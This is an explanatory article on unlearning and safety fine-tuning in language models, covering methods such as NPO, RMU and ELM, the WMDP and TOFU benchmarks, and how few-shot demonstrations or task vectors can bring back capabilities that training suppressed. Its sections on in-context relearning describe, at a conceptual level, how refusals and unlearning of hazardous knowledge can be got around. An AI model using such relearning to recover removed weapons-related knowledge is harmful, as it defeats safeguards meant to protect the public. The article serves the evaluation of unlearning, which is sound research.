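# In-context relearning of capabilities that unlearning or fine-tuning took out of language models

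## What does it mean to take a capability out of a language model?

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. It generates text by repeating this step. The probabilities depend on the model's weights and the prompt. The weights are billions of numbers set by training on a very large body of text, and they stay the same from one user to the next. The prompt is the text a user supplies on one occasion. A model can name the capital of France because training stored that association in its weights. It can also answer a question about a small firm's travel rules, which appeared in no training text, if someone pastes the rules into the prompt. Without that prompt, the model no longer has access to the rules, but it can still name the capital of France.

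In-context learning is a model's use of examples or information in its prompt to do a task, with its weights unchanged. The prompt often contains demonstrations, which are worked examples (a question with its answer, or a request with its response). A prompt with k demonstrations is called "k-shot". Fine-tuning changes the weights by training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. At each step, the training program computes a loss, a number that is high when the model's outputs are far from the wanted ones, and shifts every weight slightly to lower it. These changes remain in place for every later prompt.

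Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or behaviour and keeps the rest, usually through a special kind of fine-tuning. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, give the usual motives: models can reproduce private data and copyrighted novels, they might help someone build a biological weapon, and European and Californian law gives people a right to have their data deleted. Retraining from scratch without the offending text would be a clean solution, but it is too expensive for large models. Safety fine-tuning is a related practice that trains a model further so that it refuses or avoids certain outputs.

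A few demonstrations in the prompt sometimes restore a capability that unlearning or fine-tuning removed, without changing the weights, which is called in-context relearning. When a little further training restores the capability, it is called relearning by fine-tuning. Whether the capability's return shows that the original training failed depends on what that training was meant to achieve, and researchers use "unlearning" for several different aims.

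### The forget set, the retain set and the model that never saw the data

Two sets of text define an unlearning task. The forget set is the data whose influence should disappear, and the retain set is the data on which the model must still perform well. In the oldest formulation, the retain set is all the other training data. For large language models, it is more often a sample of general text, such as encyclopedia articles.

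That oldest formulation has a strict standard of success. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, ICML 2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", proposes reserving the term for this formulation. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, so training on a dataset yields a distribution over possible models. Unlearning is exact if it produces the same distribution as training from scratch on the training data D without the forget set F. A common relaxation allows the two distributions to differ slightly. The probability of any set of outcomes under either procedure may be at most e^ε times its probability under the other, plus δ. When ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical.

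Good unlearning therefore need not drive the score on the forget set to zero. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from MUSE, a benchmark where the task is to forget a collection of news articles. The model answers questions about those articles, and its score measures how much its answers overlap with the correct ones. The original model scored 62.9. A model retrained without the articles still scored 33.3, since some answers follow from other news or from general knowledge. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, lowered the score to 0.0, but it also lowered the score on the articles that the model should have kept to 0.0. By the strict standard, a forget-set score of 0.0 is much too low, yet a table that ranked methods by lowest forget-set score would put gradient ascent first.

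For hazardous knowledge, the strict standard also has the wrong target. Someone who wants a model without virology for weapons wants the whole subject removed, and the documents in the forget set are only a sample of it. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) use "untraining" for undoing the effect of specific examples. "Unlearning", in their narrower sense, removes the whole concept or behaviour that the examples represent, so the right comparison is a model trained on no instance of it. In their example, the forget set for a shape classifier contains one star and two circles. After perfect untraining, the classifier can still recognise the two circles, because many other circles remain in the data. After unlearning "circle or star", it should fail on all circles and stars. They concede that it may be impossible in practice to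 list every training example of a behaviour, in which case the comparison model cannot be trained.

Suppose an unlearned model answers a question correctly after reading five demonstrations. The model may have retained the knowledge, or the demonstrations may have taught it the answer or made the answer easy to guess. Distinguishing these explanations requires a never-trained control, a comparable model that never saw the forget set and receives the same prompt. If the control does just as well, the demonstrations account for the correct answer.

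Yoon and colleagues add a complication that concerns capabilities more than facts. A developer might train a model on another company's worked solutions to mathematics problems, without permission, and later have to undo it. The model could then refuse every problem in that dataset but keep the general mathematical skill it gained from the solutions. If a model trained without the solutions would lack that skill, the developer must remove the skill too. Yoon and colleagues call it a derived capability and want it tested on new problems, with the model retrained without the solutions as the reference. Most papers in the field have not adopted their terminology and use "unlearning" in the broad sense, as does the rest of this discussion.

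### Removal and suppression

A language model computes in layers. Each layer takes a long list of numbers, called activations, from the layer before it and passes on a new list, and the last layer produces the probabilities of the next token. Unlearning can have two outcomes: removal, where the weights no longer hold the information in a form that the model's later computation could use, or suppression, where the information remains in the weights but ordinary queries no longer bring it out.

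Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, make a very similar distinction for lawyers and policymakers as well as engineers. They use "removal" for taking out the influence of particular training data, which in the clearest case means training a new model without that data, and "suppression" for limiting what a model outputs. They argue that neither can replace the other. A model with suppressed outputs may still carry the information in its parameters, and a model trained without a certain phone number may still produce that number because it has learned what phone numbers look like. They also describe a patient whose records were not used in training. The model's weights contain nothing about her, but when a user types in some public facts about her, the model combines them with patterns from similar patients and infers her state of health,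 which is the output that removal was supposed to prevent.

A low test score does not show whether a model has lost information or only stopped printing it. Suppose a test asks for the birthplace of an invented novelist, and two models give the same wrong town. In one model no layer computes the birthplace any more, while in the other the middle layers compute it exactly as before and the last few layers make the model less likely to print it. As long as the two models print the same answers, any score based only on those answers will be the same, however many questions the test contains. Many different weight settings produce the same wrong answers, and only some of them lack the information. A model that learned to reply "I don't know" whenever the novelist's name comes up also gets the same score. Telling these cases apart requires other evidence, such as the model's answers to a changed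 prompt, its behavior after further training, or measurements of its activations.

Suppressing a capability may sometimes be as good as removing it. If no user can get the text of a novel out of a model, the publisher has what it wanted, whatever the weights contain. Yoon and colleagues accept this for cases where the goal is only to control outputs. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, likewise count suppression as a sufficient defence against verbatim copying. They require more for hazardous knowledge and for backdoors (harmful responses that someone planted in the training data behind a trigger), because an attacker is willing to search for ways around the suppression and may have a copy of the weights. For these threats they require what they call true forgetting, which is equivalence to a model retrained without the forget set. They find that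 none of the method families they reviewed, in a literature that runs to mid-2026, achieves it. But a model can differ from a retrained one in many ways unrelated to leftover knowledge, so failing this test does not show that its knowledge was only suppressed.

### WMDP and the meaning of 25 per cent

The most popular test for the loss of hazardous knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Li, Pan and colleagues spent over $200,000 on it (*The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024). Academics and technical consultants wrote multiple-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge, because a public list of dangerous facts would help an attacker. The team also filtered out sensitive and export-controlled material. Their paper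 counts 4,157 questions. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) describes a smaller set, with about 1,270 questions in biology, 1,990 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. Researchers usually report a model's WMDP score beside its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, to show what the model kept.

Every WMDP question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25 per cent. On the crude assumption that a language model can answer a fraction k of the questions and guesses on the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 64.4 per cent corresponds to k of about 53 per cent, and a score of 30.5 per cent to about 7 per cent. Guessing on 1,270 questions gives a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points, so 30.5 per cent is well above what guessing alone would produce. Some of that excess may come from options that a reader could rule out without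 special knowledge, and a never-trained control would show how much.

The scores below come from *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024), which compares its own method, ELM, with RMU, the method from the WMDP paper.

| Model | Version | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | original | 64.4 | 44.3 | 58.5 |
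| Zephyr-7B | after RMU | 30.5 | 27.3 | 57.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | after ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 |
| Llama3-8B | original | 71.2 | 45.3 | 62.1 |
| Llama3-8B | after RMU | 49.4 | 37.0 | 40.1 |
| Llama3-8B | after ELM | 33.3 | 26.6 | 57.2 |

On Zephyr, both methods lower the biology score most of the way to chance and reduce MMLU by one or two points. RMU does far worse on Llama3-8B, where it reduces MMLU by 22 points and still leaves biology at 49.4. The Llama figures are weak evidence of RMU's best performance, because the comparison comes from researchers promoting a rival method and settings often need adjusting for each model.

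Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help an attacker. This is reasonable for a model that nobody has tampered with, since nothing in its training would make it fail questions it could answer. The inference is much shakier after unlearning, because the training directly targeted performance on such material and could have lowered it either by removing the knowledge or by making the model fail questions it could still answer. Li and colleagues were aware of this problem and backed the score with a probe (a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations), which they report did not recover the knowledge. Yoon and colleagues classify WMDP as a measure of capability suppression, partly because it comes with no retrained model for comparison. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*,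 Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) object to the multiple-choice format. In their experiments, multiple-choice accuracy often overstated the success of unlearning compared with questions that the model had to answer in its own words.

### Lowering the probability of an answer

Most unlearning methods train the model on the sum of a forget loss, computed on the forget set, and a retain loss, computed on the retain set, with a multiplier λ that sets the balance between them. The retain loss is usually the ordinary training loss, which keeps the model good at predicting the text it should still handle. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

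Gradient ascent has the simplest loss for the forget set. Let p be the probability that the current model gives to the answer in the forget set, given the matching question. Ordinary training minimises −log p, which makes the answer more likely. Gradient ascent minimises log p instead. But log p has no lower bound. Each tenfold drop in p lowers the loss by the same 2.3, whether p goes from 0.1 to 0.01 or from one in a million to one in ten million, so training keeps changing the weights long after the answer has vanished from the outputs. The model soon loses all general usefulness and writes gibberish, which Zhang and colleagues call catastrophic collapse. Adding the retain loss gives a variant called gradient difference, which delays the damage.

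Gradient ascent constrains only the probability of particular strings of text after particular prompts. It does not specify what the model should write instead, how it should respond when the question is reworded, or anything about its activations.

Negative preference optimization, or NPO, is the repair that Zhang and colleagues proposed. It starts from a technique for training models on human preferences, direct preference optimization (DPO), in which each example pairs a better response with a worse one. NPO treats the forget-set answer as a worse response that has no better partner. Write p₀ for the probability that the original model gave to the answer. (Papers write π_θ for the current model and π_ref for the original, or reference, model.) The loss, averaged over the forget set, is

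(2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β),

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. As p shrinks, the term in brackets approaches 1, its logarithm approaches 0, and the loss can fall no further. The direction in which NPO moves the weights for a given example is the same as under gradient ascent, but the size of the move carries an extra weight, 2(p/p₀)^β / (1 + (p/p₀)^β).

For example, suppose β = 1 and the original model gave the target answer to a question with probability 0.5.

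| Current probability p | p/p₀ | NPO loss | Weight on the push, NPO | Weight on the push, gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.386 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.191 | 0.182 | 1 |
| 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 1 |
| 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 1 |

At the start, gradient ascent and NPO give the gradient the same weight. By the time the model gives the answer once in two hundred tries (p = 0.005), NPO's weight has fallen to a fiftieth of its starting value and its loss by more than 98 per cent, so lowering p further reduces the loss very little. With a smaller β, the weight falls more slowly. At β = 0.1 it is still 0.77 when p = 0.005, and as β approaches zero NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues proved for logistic regression, a much simpler model than a language model, that the distance from the starting parameters grows in proportion to the number of steps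 under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of the number of steps under NPO.

The fading gradient makes NPO usable, but it also bears on whether NPO removes the capability. The loss depends on the weights only through p, so it is near its minimum whenever p is small, whatever changed inside the model. Training can lower p by erasing the association, or by leaving it in place and blocking its path to the output. Once p is low, the loss is no lower for erasing than for blocking, and little gradient remains to move the model from one to the other.

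Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a set of 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each, which a model first learns by fine-tuning and then has to partly forget. Because the authors are invented, retraining without some of them takes little compute and gives a true reference for comparison. When the task was to forget 10 per cent of the authors, NPO with a retain loss was the only method compared that passed a statistical test of similarity to the retrained model. The unlearned model wrote fluent sentences of the right form with wrong facts, which resembles the behaviour of a model never trained on those authors. The test, which compares only outputs, confirms that the unlearned and retrained models distribute probability over right and wrong answers in a similar way.

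SimNPO, from the *Simplicity Prevails* paper, drops the comparison with the original model. Fan and colleagues noticed that at the first step p equals p₀ for every example, so every weight is 1 and NPO starts as gradient ascent. They also thought it wasteful to demand the same proportional drop for an answer the original model barely knew as for one it had memorised. For an answer of |y| tokens, SimNPO replaces the ratio p/p₀ with p^(1/|y|), a kind of average probability per token, and in its usual form the loss becomes (2/β) · log(1 + p^(β/|y|)). On the task of forgetting 5 per cent of the TOFU authors, SimNPO had a p-value of 0.99 on the similarity test, against 0.79 for NPO, where 1 means no detectable difference from the retrained model. General usefulness was 0.58 for SimNPO, 0.57 for NPO and 0.62 for the retrained model. SimNPO still constrains the probability of the forget-set answers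 and leaves the same things unconstrained as before.

### Disturbing the activations of one layer

RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, computes its loss from the model's internal activations rather than its outputs. Li and colleagues introduced an early form of it with WMDP, under the name CUT. The procedure picks a middle layer and a random vector u, multiplied by a constant c that sets its length. The forget loss is the squared distance between c·u and the activations at that layer on text from the forget set, such as biology papers. Training therefore pushes those activations towards the same meaningless point whatever the text is about. A second term keeps the activations on retain text close to those of the original model.

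The layers above receive a signal that has little to do with the question, and their output on such topics degrades. Gandikota and colleagues measured this on Zephyr by using a second language model to compute the perplexity of the generated text, which is higher when the text is harder to predict. On the erased subjects, text from RMU models had a perplexity of 24.8, against 6.0 for the original model's text, which is a sign of incoherent writing. Such a model scores near 25 per cent on WMDP because its choice among the four options has become close to arbitrary.

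RMU's loss depends only on the computation up to the chosen layer, so it doesn't update the weights above that layer, and any knowledge they store is unchanged. The same weights must map forget text to c·u while treating retain text normally, so the lower layers have to tell the two apart. Training constrains how they handle text like that in the forget set, but how they handle a prompt that mixes the two kinds of text, or approaches the subject in an unusual form, depends on generalisation. RMU has the advantage of reaching further into the model than NPO, but knowledge can remain intact in the layers before and after the one whose activations it scrambles.

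### Giving the model something else to write

The losses so far tell a model what to avoid. Others supply a replacement.

Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) trains a model on an altered version of its own predictions. Gandikota and colleagues run the original model on a forget text three times: once as it is, once with a preface that attributes the text to an expert in the subject, and once with a preface that attributes it to a novice. For each possible next token, they multiply the plain probability by the ratio of the novice probability to the expert probability, raised to a power η that controls the strength, and then rescale the results to sum to one. With η = 1, a technical term with a plain probability of 0.4, a novice probability of 0.2 and an expert probability of 0.6 falls to 0.13 before rescaling. A vaguer word with a plain probability of 0.1, a novice probability of 0.15 and an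 expert probability of 0.05 rises to 0.3, which makes it more likely than the technical term. They train the new model to reproduce these adjusted probabilities on forget text and the original probabilities on retain text.

ELM specifies the probability of every possible next token, whereas NPO specifies one number per answer. ELM's models also write more fluently than RMU's on the erased subjects (a perplexity of 10.9 on the same measure). But ELM's target is still a constraint on outputs, and a model that writes like a novice while retaining the expert's knowledge would meet it perfectly. Gandikota and colleagues restrict the weight changes to small add-on matrices in the early layers, where earlier research had located much factual knowledge. This limits where the weights change but does not guarantee that the knowledge is erased.

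*Who's Harry Potter* (2023), by Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich, describes an earlier method related to ELM that tries to make a chat model forget the novels. The method first trains a copy of the model further on the books, then compares the copy with the original to identify words peculiar to them. It then trains the original in the ordinary way on versions of the text that replace those words with generic alternatives, so that the model continues a passage about a boy wizard as it would a passage about any boy. This constrains how the model continues passages that resemble the books. The method acts on the old association only by training a new one that competes with it, so Yoon and colleagues classify it as knowledge editing, which overwrites an answer without removing the influence of the data behind it. Gandikota and colleagues found that the method did not fully eliminate the knowledge.

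Safety fine-tuning most often works from preferences. People, or another model, compare two responses to the same request, and training makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Some developers first fit a separate reward model to the comparisons and then train the language model to score well on it, while DPO computes its loss directly from the pairs. For a harmful request, the better response is a refusal. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between how much the refusal and the harmful response have each gained in likelihood relative to the original model. Training can widen this gap by making the refusal more likely or the harmful response less likely, without removing the information behind the harmful response. A model has to recognise a dangerous request in order to refuse it, so some knowledge of the subject must survive. Li and colleagues argued for unlearning partly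 because adversarial prompts can get around a refusal but can't draw out knowledge the model no longer has.

NPO uses the same loss as DPO but without the term for the preferred response. A simpler variant, IDK, fine-tunes the model to answer forget-set questions with some form of "I don't know". Researchers use both IDK and DPO for unlearning, with the refusal as the preferred answer. Used this way, they differ from safety fine-tuning mostly in what the researchers intend.

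### Which methods are still in use in 2026

All these objectives date from 2024 or earlier, and most are still used as baselines for new methods. The benchmark study by Fan and colleagues, due at a conference in February 2027, compares twelve methods in three families. Gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO drive outputs away from those of the original model. RMU is the main method in the family that disturbs activations. The third family, based on rejection, contains ELM, DPO and an extended form of IDK. ELM fits oddly there, because its stated aim is to produce fluent text at a novice's level. Yoon and colleagues classify methods by intention and get similar groups: suppression (gradient ascent and NPO), obfuscation (RMU) and alignment (refusals).

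NPO is also among the methods in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026), and SimNPO is among those in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026). The second paper describes SimNPO as having no explicit retain objective, but SimNPO's inventors ran it with a retain loss, so two results under the same name may come from different training. Plain gradient ascent is now used mainly as a reference point for collapse, and in the twelve-method comparison *Who's Harry Potter* is now the name of a test rather than one of the methods. Four of the twelve methods add protection against later tampering with the weights. Two of these are built on NPO and two on RMU, so newer designs still use the losses of early 2024.

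## How could a few examples bring a lost capability back?

An unlearned model might get the birthplace of an invented novelist wrong, then give the right town once its prompt contains five demonstrations about the same author. The demonstrations may have named the town or hinted at it. They may instead have indicated which stored task or topic the user means. Five correct answers about the novelist's life make a sixth correct answer more likely, and the model can then draw on a fact still in its weights. Or the demonstrations may have changed how the model answers. After five short, direct answers in the prompt, a model trained to reply "I don't know" continues in the same style.

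These effects lead to different predictions, depending on what the earlier training did.

| What the demonstrations do | If the capability was removed | If it was suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Supply information | The model gives the answers that the prompt states or implies, and no others | The same |
| Signal a stored task or topic | The model does no better than a never-trained control | Correct answers return even to questions that the demonstrations don't cover |
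| Change how the model answers | The answers take the right form, but the facts are wrong or guessed | Correct answers return if only the form of the reply was blocking them |

A correct answer is therefore evidence of suppression only if the prompt doesn't contain or imply it. Multiple-choice scores can also rise without any knowledge returning. A model that refuses every WMDP question scores zero, and demonstrations that only get it to pick letters at random will raise its score to about 25 per cent. The effects can occur together, since the same five examples may contain a useful fact, identify the topic and show that a direct answer is expected.

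The table covers facts, but some capabilities are simple rules, such as writing a word in capitals. A few demonstrations can convey the whole rule, so a model could relearn the capability from the prompt even if it had been completely removed.

### Inferring the task from the examples

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) worked out mathematically how examples could select a stored task. Documents in the training data are coherent. A short biography, for example, typically moves from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer what kind of document the text is. Xie and colleagues use "concept" for the hidden property that governs a document. When the document is a list of examples, the concept amounts to a task. If a prompt calls Albert Einstein German and Mahatma Gandhi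 Indian and ends with "Marie Curie was", the model infers that the text pairs names with nationalities and continues with "Polish".

Write θ for a task. The probability of an answer is an average over all the tasks the model has stored:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | θ, prompt) · p(θ | prompt), summed over θ.

The first factor is what the model would answer if it were certain of the task. The second is how much weight the task gets after the model has read the prompt. By Bayes' rule, that weight is proportional to p(prompt | θ) · p(θ), where p(θ) is the task's prior weight, before any examples. Each example multiplies a task's weight by the probability of that example under the task, so tasks that fit the examples badly lose weight exponentially as examples accumulate. On this account, the demonstrations only select among tasks that the model learned in training, rather than teaching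 it anything.

A list of examples differs from ordinary text, because real biographies seldom jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and each jump makes the evidence about the task less clear. Xie and colleagues prove that the model's best guess still becomes optimal as the number of examples grows, as long as the evidence each example gives for the right task outweighs the confusion from the jumps. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence. The proof assumes that the right task is in the training data and has a nonzero prior probability.

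"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" also reports experiments on small models trained on artificial documents generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. Extra examples made no difference when the training data contained only one concept, and in-context learning failed when the prompts came from five concepts absent from training. Those absent concepts are the closest analogue to a removed task. But the models were tiny by current standards, and larger ones can learn some new tasks from a prompt, so the failure may not generalize to them.

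Training could damage two parts of the formula. It could lower the weight of a task but leave the answers under that task intact, which would be suppression. Or it could corrupt the answers, so that the model identifies the task correctly but can't produce the right answers, which is closer to removal. Demonstrations that only signal a task can repair the first kind of damage but not the second.

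### How many examples would it take?

A simplified case gives a sense of scale. The numbers here are an illustration and don't come from any experiment. Suppose the model chooses between two tasks: answering correctly, which training has cut to a prior weight of π, and some rival, such as refusing, which has the remaining 1 − π. Suppose also that each demonstration is r times as probable under the first task as under the rival. After k demonstrations, the odds in favour of answering correctly are

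π/(1 − π) · r^k,

and they are even when

k = log((1 − π)/π) / log r.

| Prior weight π | Examples needed if r = 2 | Examples needed if r = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 13.3 | 4.0 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 26.6 | 8.0 |
| 0 | no number suffices | no number suffices |

If training makes a task ten thousand times less likely, lowering π from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸, the user needs only four more examples to recover it when r is 10. The recovery is also sudden: with π = 10⁻⁴ and r = 10, the task has a weight of 1 per cent after two examples, 9 per cent after three, 50 per cent after four and 91 per cent after five. A researcher who stopped at two examples would probably conclude that the capability was gone.

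If the capability doesn't return after five examples, π may be well below 10⁻⁵, the examples may be weaker evidence than the researcher assumed, or the task may really be gone. More examples would eventually help in the first two cases but not in the third, and no finite number of failures can establish that the task is gone.

This arithmetic is simplified. It treats every example as equally informative and ignores their order, but in Xie and colleagues' experiments, reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, and in some settings a few examples did worse than none. It also covers only two tasks, while real models have learned many more. Training may change r as well as π, by making the model worse at inferring anything from examples. Setting π to exactly zero is also an idealisation, because a language model gives every continuation some probability.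 Removal is more likely to make the model answer badly even when it infers the right task.

Researchers also dispute whether large models follow Bayes' rule at all. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models to inform statistical predictions, cites evidence that they violate the martingale property. Roughly, a learner has this property if its current prediction equals the average of the predictions it expects to make after seeing more data. A Bayesian learner must have it when the order of the data carries no information.

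*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) turned the same reasoning into a formula that can be fitted to data. The researchers measured how the probability of the correct answer rises with the number of examples, then estimated the prior weight of each task, the probability that each task gives to its own examples (a measure of task knowledge), and a coefficient for how much the model gains from each example. The next table, again with illustrative numbers, shows why the curve of probability against number of examples could separate the two kinds of damage. The intact model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 under the right task and 0.08 under the rival, and the two tasks start with equal weight.

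| Examples in the prompt | Intact model | Prior weight cut to 10⁻⁴ | Knowledge damaged (0.8 falls to 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.20 |

If the prior weight on a capability is cut, the model needs more examples to recover it, but the performance it finally reaches is unchanged. Damaging the underlying knowledge lowers that final performance, and extra examples can't restore it.

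Arora and colleagues trained small models on artificial data from five sources and then fine-tuned them on only one. A little fine-tuning sharply shifted the prior weights towards the favoured source but left the knowledge of the other four mostly unchanged. More fine-tuning changed the knowledge too. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before examples could no longer bring the other four sources back. Preference training with DPO damaged more of the knowledge, including knowledge of the source it was meant to favour. So the training method may affect whether a capability is suppressed or partly removed, at least in toy models.

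These estimates are only as reliable as the formula they come from. On the toy models, the formula predicted the rest of a curve from its first 5 per cent better than three rival formulas did. On seven real models, most of the differences between the formulas weren't statistically significant, and Arora and colleagues say they haven't shown language models to be Bayesian. If a formula without prior weights fits equally well, a drop in the fitted prior weight is weak evidence about what changed inside the model.

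### Recognising a task and learning a new one

Under the latent-task account, in-context learning only selects among tasks the model already learned in training. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) tested how far that holds. The paper distinguishes task recognition, in which a model identifies a familiar task and applies what it learned in training, from task learning, in which it uses the demonstrations to learn a new mapping from inputs to answers.

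They separated recognizing a task from learning it by changing the labels in the demonstrations. In the ordinary condition, a prompt for classifying film reviews pairs each review with its correct label. In the second, they drew the labels at random, so a glowing review might be labeled "negative". A model can't learn the correct mapping from these pairs, but the reviews and the words "positive" and "negative" still show what the task is, so any remaining success comes from recognition. In the third, they replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, such as 0 and 1, and gave no description of the task, so a model can succeed only by working out the mapping from the pairs. They ran all three conditions on 16 classification datasets with three families of models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters.

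With random labels, even the smallest models scored above chance, but accuracy hardly rose with model size or with more examples. The smallest GPT-3 model beat chance by about 10 points with eight examples. With arbitrary symbols, small models did poorly regardless of the number of examples, while large models improved steadily as the number of examples grew. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did about as well on arbitrary symbols as on the ordinary labels.

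The flat curve for recognition is compatible with the arithmetic above, in which every example counts, because these were familiar tasks in models that nobody had trained to forget them. If a task starts with a weight of 0.1 and r is 10, a single example brings it to even odds, and there is nothing left to gain between eight examples and 32. After suppression, the same process could need many more examples before it levels off.

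If the demonstrations restore a capability by helping the model recognize a task it can still do, their answers need not be correct, because their subject and format identify the task. If the model is instead learning the task again, wrong answers should prevent the capability from returning, and larger models should benefit more. The distinction matters most for capabilities that consist of a rule. A large model that has completely lost the ability to sort reviews by sentiment might relearn it from 16 examples, but it can't learn where a particular novelist was born from any number of examples about other novelists.

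Pan and colleagues concede that the boundary isn't sharp. A large model might handle the arbitrary symbols by linking the pattern back to "positive" and "negative", which would be a more advanced kind of recognition. They also tested only classification. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tracked both abilities during training and found that they compete, and that stronger competition goes with worse in-context learning. How a model uses demonstrations therefore depends partly on how its original training balanced the two abilities, even before anyone tries to remove a capability.

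### A task as a single vector

Both accounts so far describe behaviour. Two papers from October 2023 looked for the inferred task inside the model, in its activations.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts made of pairs joined by an arrow, such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green", followed by a query and a final arrow. They suspected that the early layers compress the examples into one list of numbers at the final arrow, and that the later layers apply it to the query. To test this, they ran the model on the examples with a dummy query, such as "Plum", and recorded the activation at the final arrow in a middle layer. They then ran the model on the real query without examples and replaced the activation at the arrow with the recorded one, a technique called patching. Because the recorded activation, the task vector, came from a run with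 the dummy query, it can't contain the answer to the real one.

The experiments covered 18 simple tasks, including translation, plurals and the capitals of countries, on models with up to 30 billion parameters. With the task vector, the models kept about 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy they had with full demonstrations. Without demonstrations or a vector, they reached only 10 to 20 per cent. In a further test, the prompt showed one task while the patched vector came from another. When the demonstrations turned verbs into the past tense and the vector came from examples of the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95 per cent of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, the output matched the vector's task in 77 and 78 per cent of cases. The later layers seem to rely mainly on the vector, even when the examples are available.

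Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the task vector to particular attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. They gave the model demonstrations with shuffled answers, which made it do badly. Then they replaced the output of one head at a time with that head's average output on correct demonstrations and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they selected the ten heads with the largest effect and summed their average outputs. They call the sum a function vector, another name for a task vector.

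With no demonstrations in the prompt, adding this vector about a third of the way through the model's layers raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent in GPT-J and from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. These figures cover only queries that the model could answer with ten demonstrations, so they measure how much of its in-context performance the vector can reproduce. In ordinary prose, adding the vector for opposites raised the rate at which GPT-J completed "The word 'x' means" with the opposite of the word from 1.5 to 55.2 per cent.

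The vector had little effect when Todd and colleagues added it in the late layers, which suggests that it sets off further computation there. They conclude that it triggers a procedure rather than carrying it out. For example, a vector for "name the capital" comes from a handful of example countries and is the same whether the query is Peru or Norway, so it can't contain Lima or Oslo, and the model has to get the capital from its weights. This is a concrete mechanism by which examples could signal a stored task. If unlearning left the capitals in place and only stopped ordinary queries from producing the vector, demonstrations could restore the answers by producing it again. If unlearning destroyed the capitals, the vector couldn't restore the answers because the model would have no capitals to retrieve.

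Later work defines task vectors more precisely but doesn't fully explain them. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a vector as formed when inserting it works nearly as well as giving the demonstrations and better than giving none. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a linear combination, or weighted sum, of the demonstrations. If so, it may carry some of the examples' own content as well as a signal for a stored task, and restoring a capability by patching in the vector wouldn't prove that the capability was stored elsewhere in the model. The same paper says it is poorly understood how task vectors emerge, work and encode a task. Hendel and colleagues tested only tasks with single-token answers, so their results don't show that one vector could represent a long capability such as planning an experiment.

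### Does forgetting overwrite a task or stop activating it?

Fine-tuning a model on new material often makes it worse at old tasks. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The forgetting is a side effect, whereas unlearning trains the model directly against the old answers, so findings about one may not carry over to the other. But catastrophic forgetting is easier to study, and it raises the same question of whether training overwrote the old capability or only made it harder to access.

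In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024), Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan proposed that forgetting comes from conflict between the tasks a model can perform. In their account, a fine-tuned model may infer the new task when it should infer the old one, and a different prompt can then bring the lost capability back.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, used task vectors to look for this inside models. They fine-tuned four chat models on one task after another and repeatedly tested them on four others, including two multiple-choice tests of common sense. When a score fell, the task vector for that test usually moved away from its original direction, and when the score recovered, the vector moved back. Some scores recovered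 without retraining on the old task. On an object-counting test, one model fell to 67 per cent of its starting score, then reached 122 per cent two stages later.

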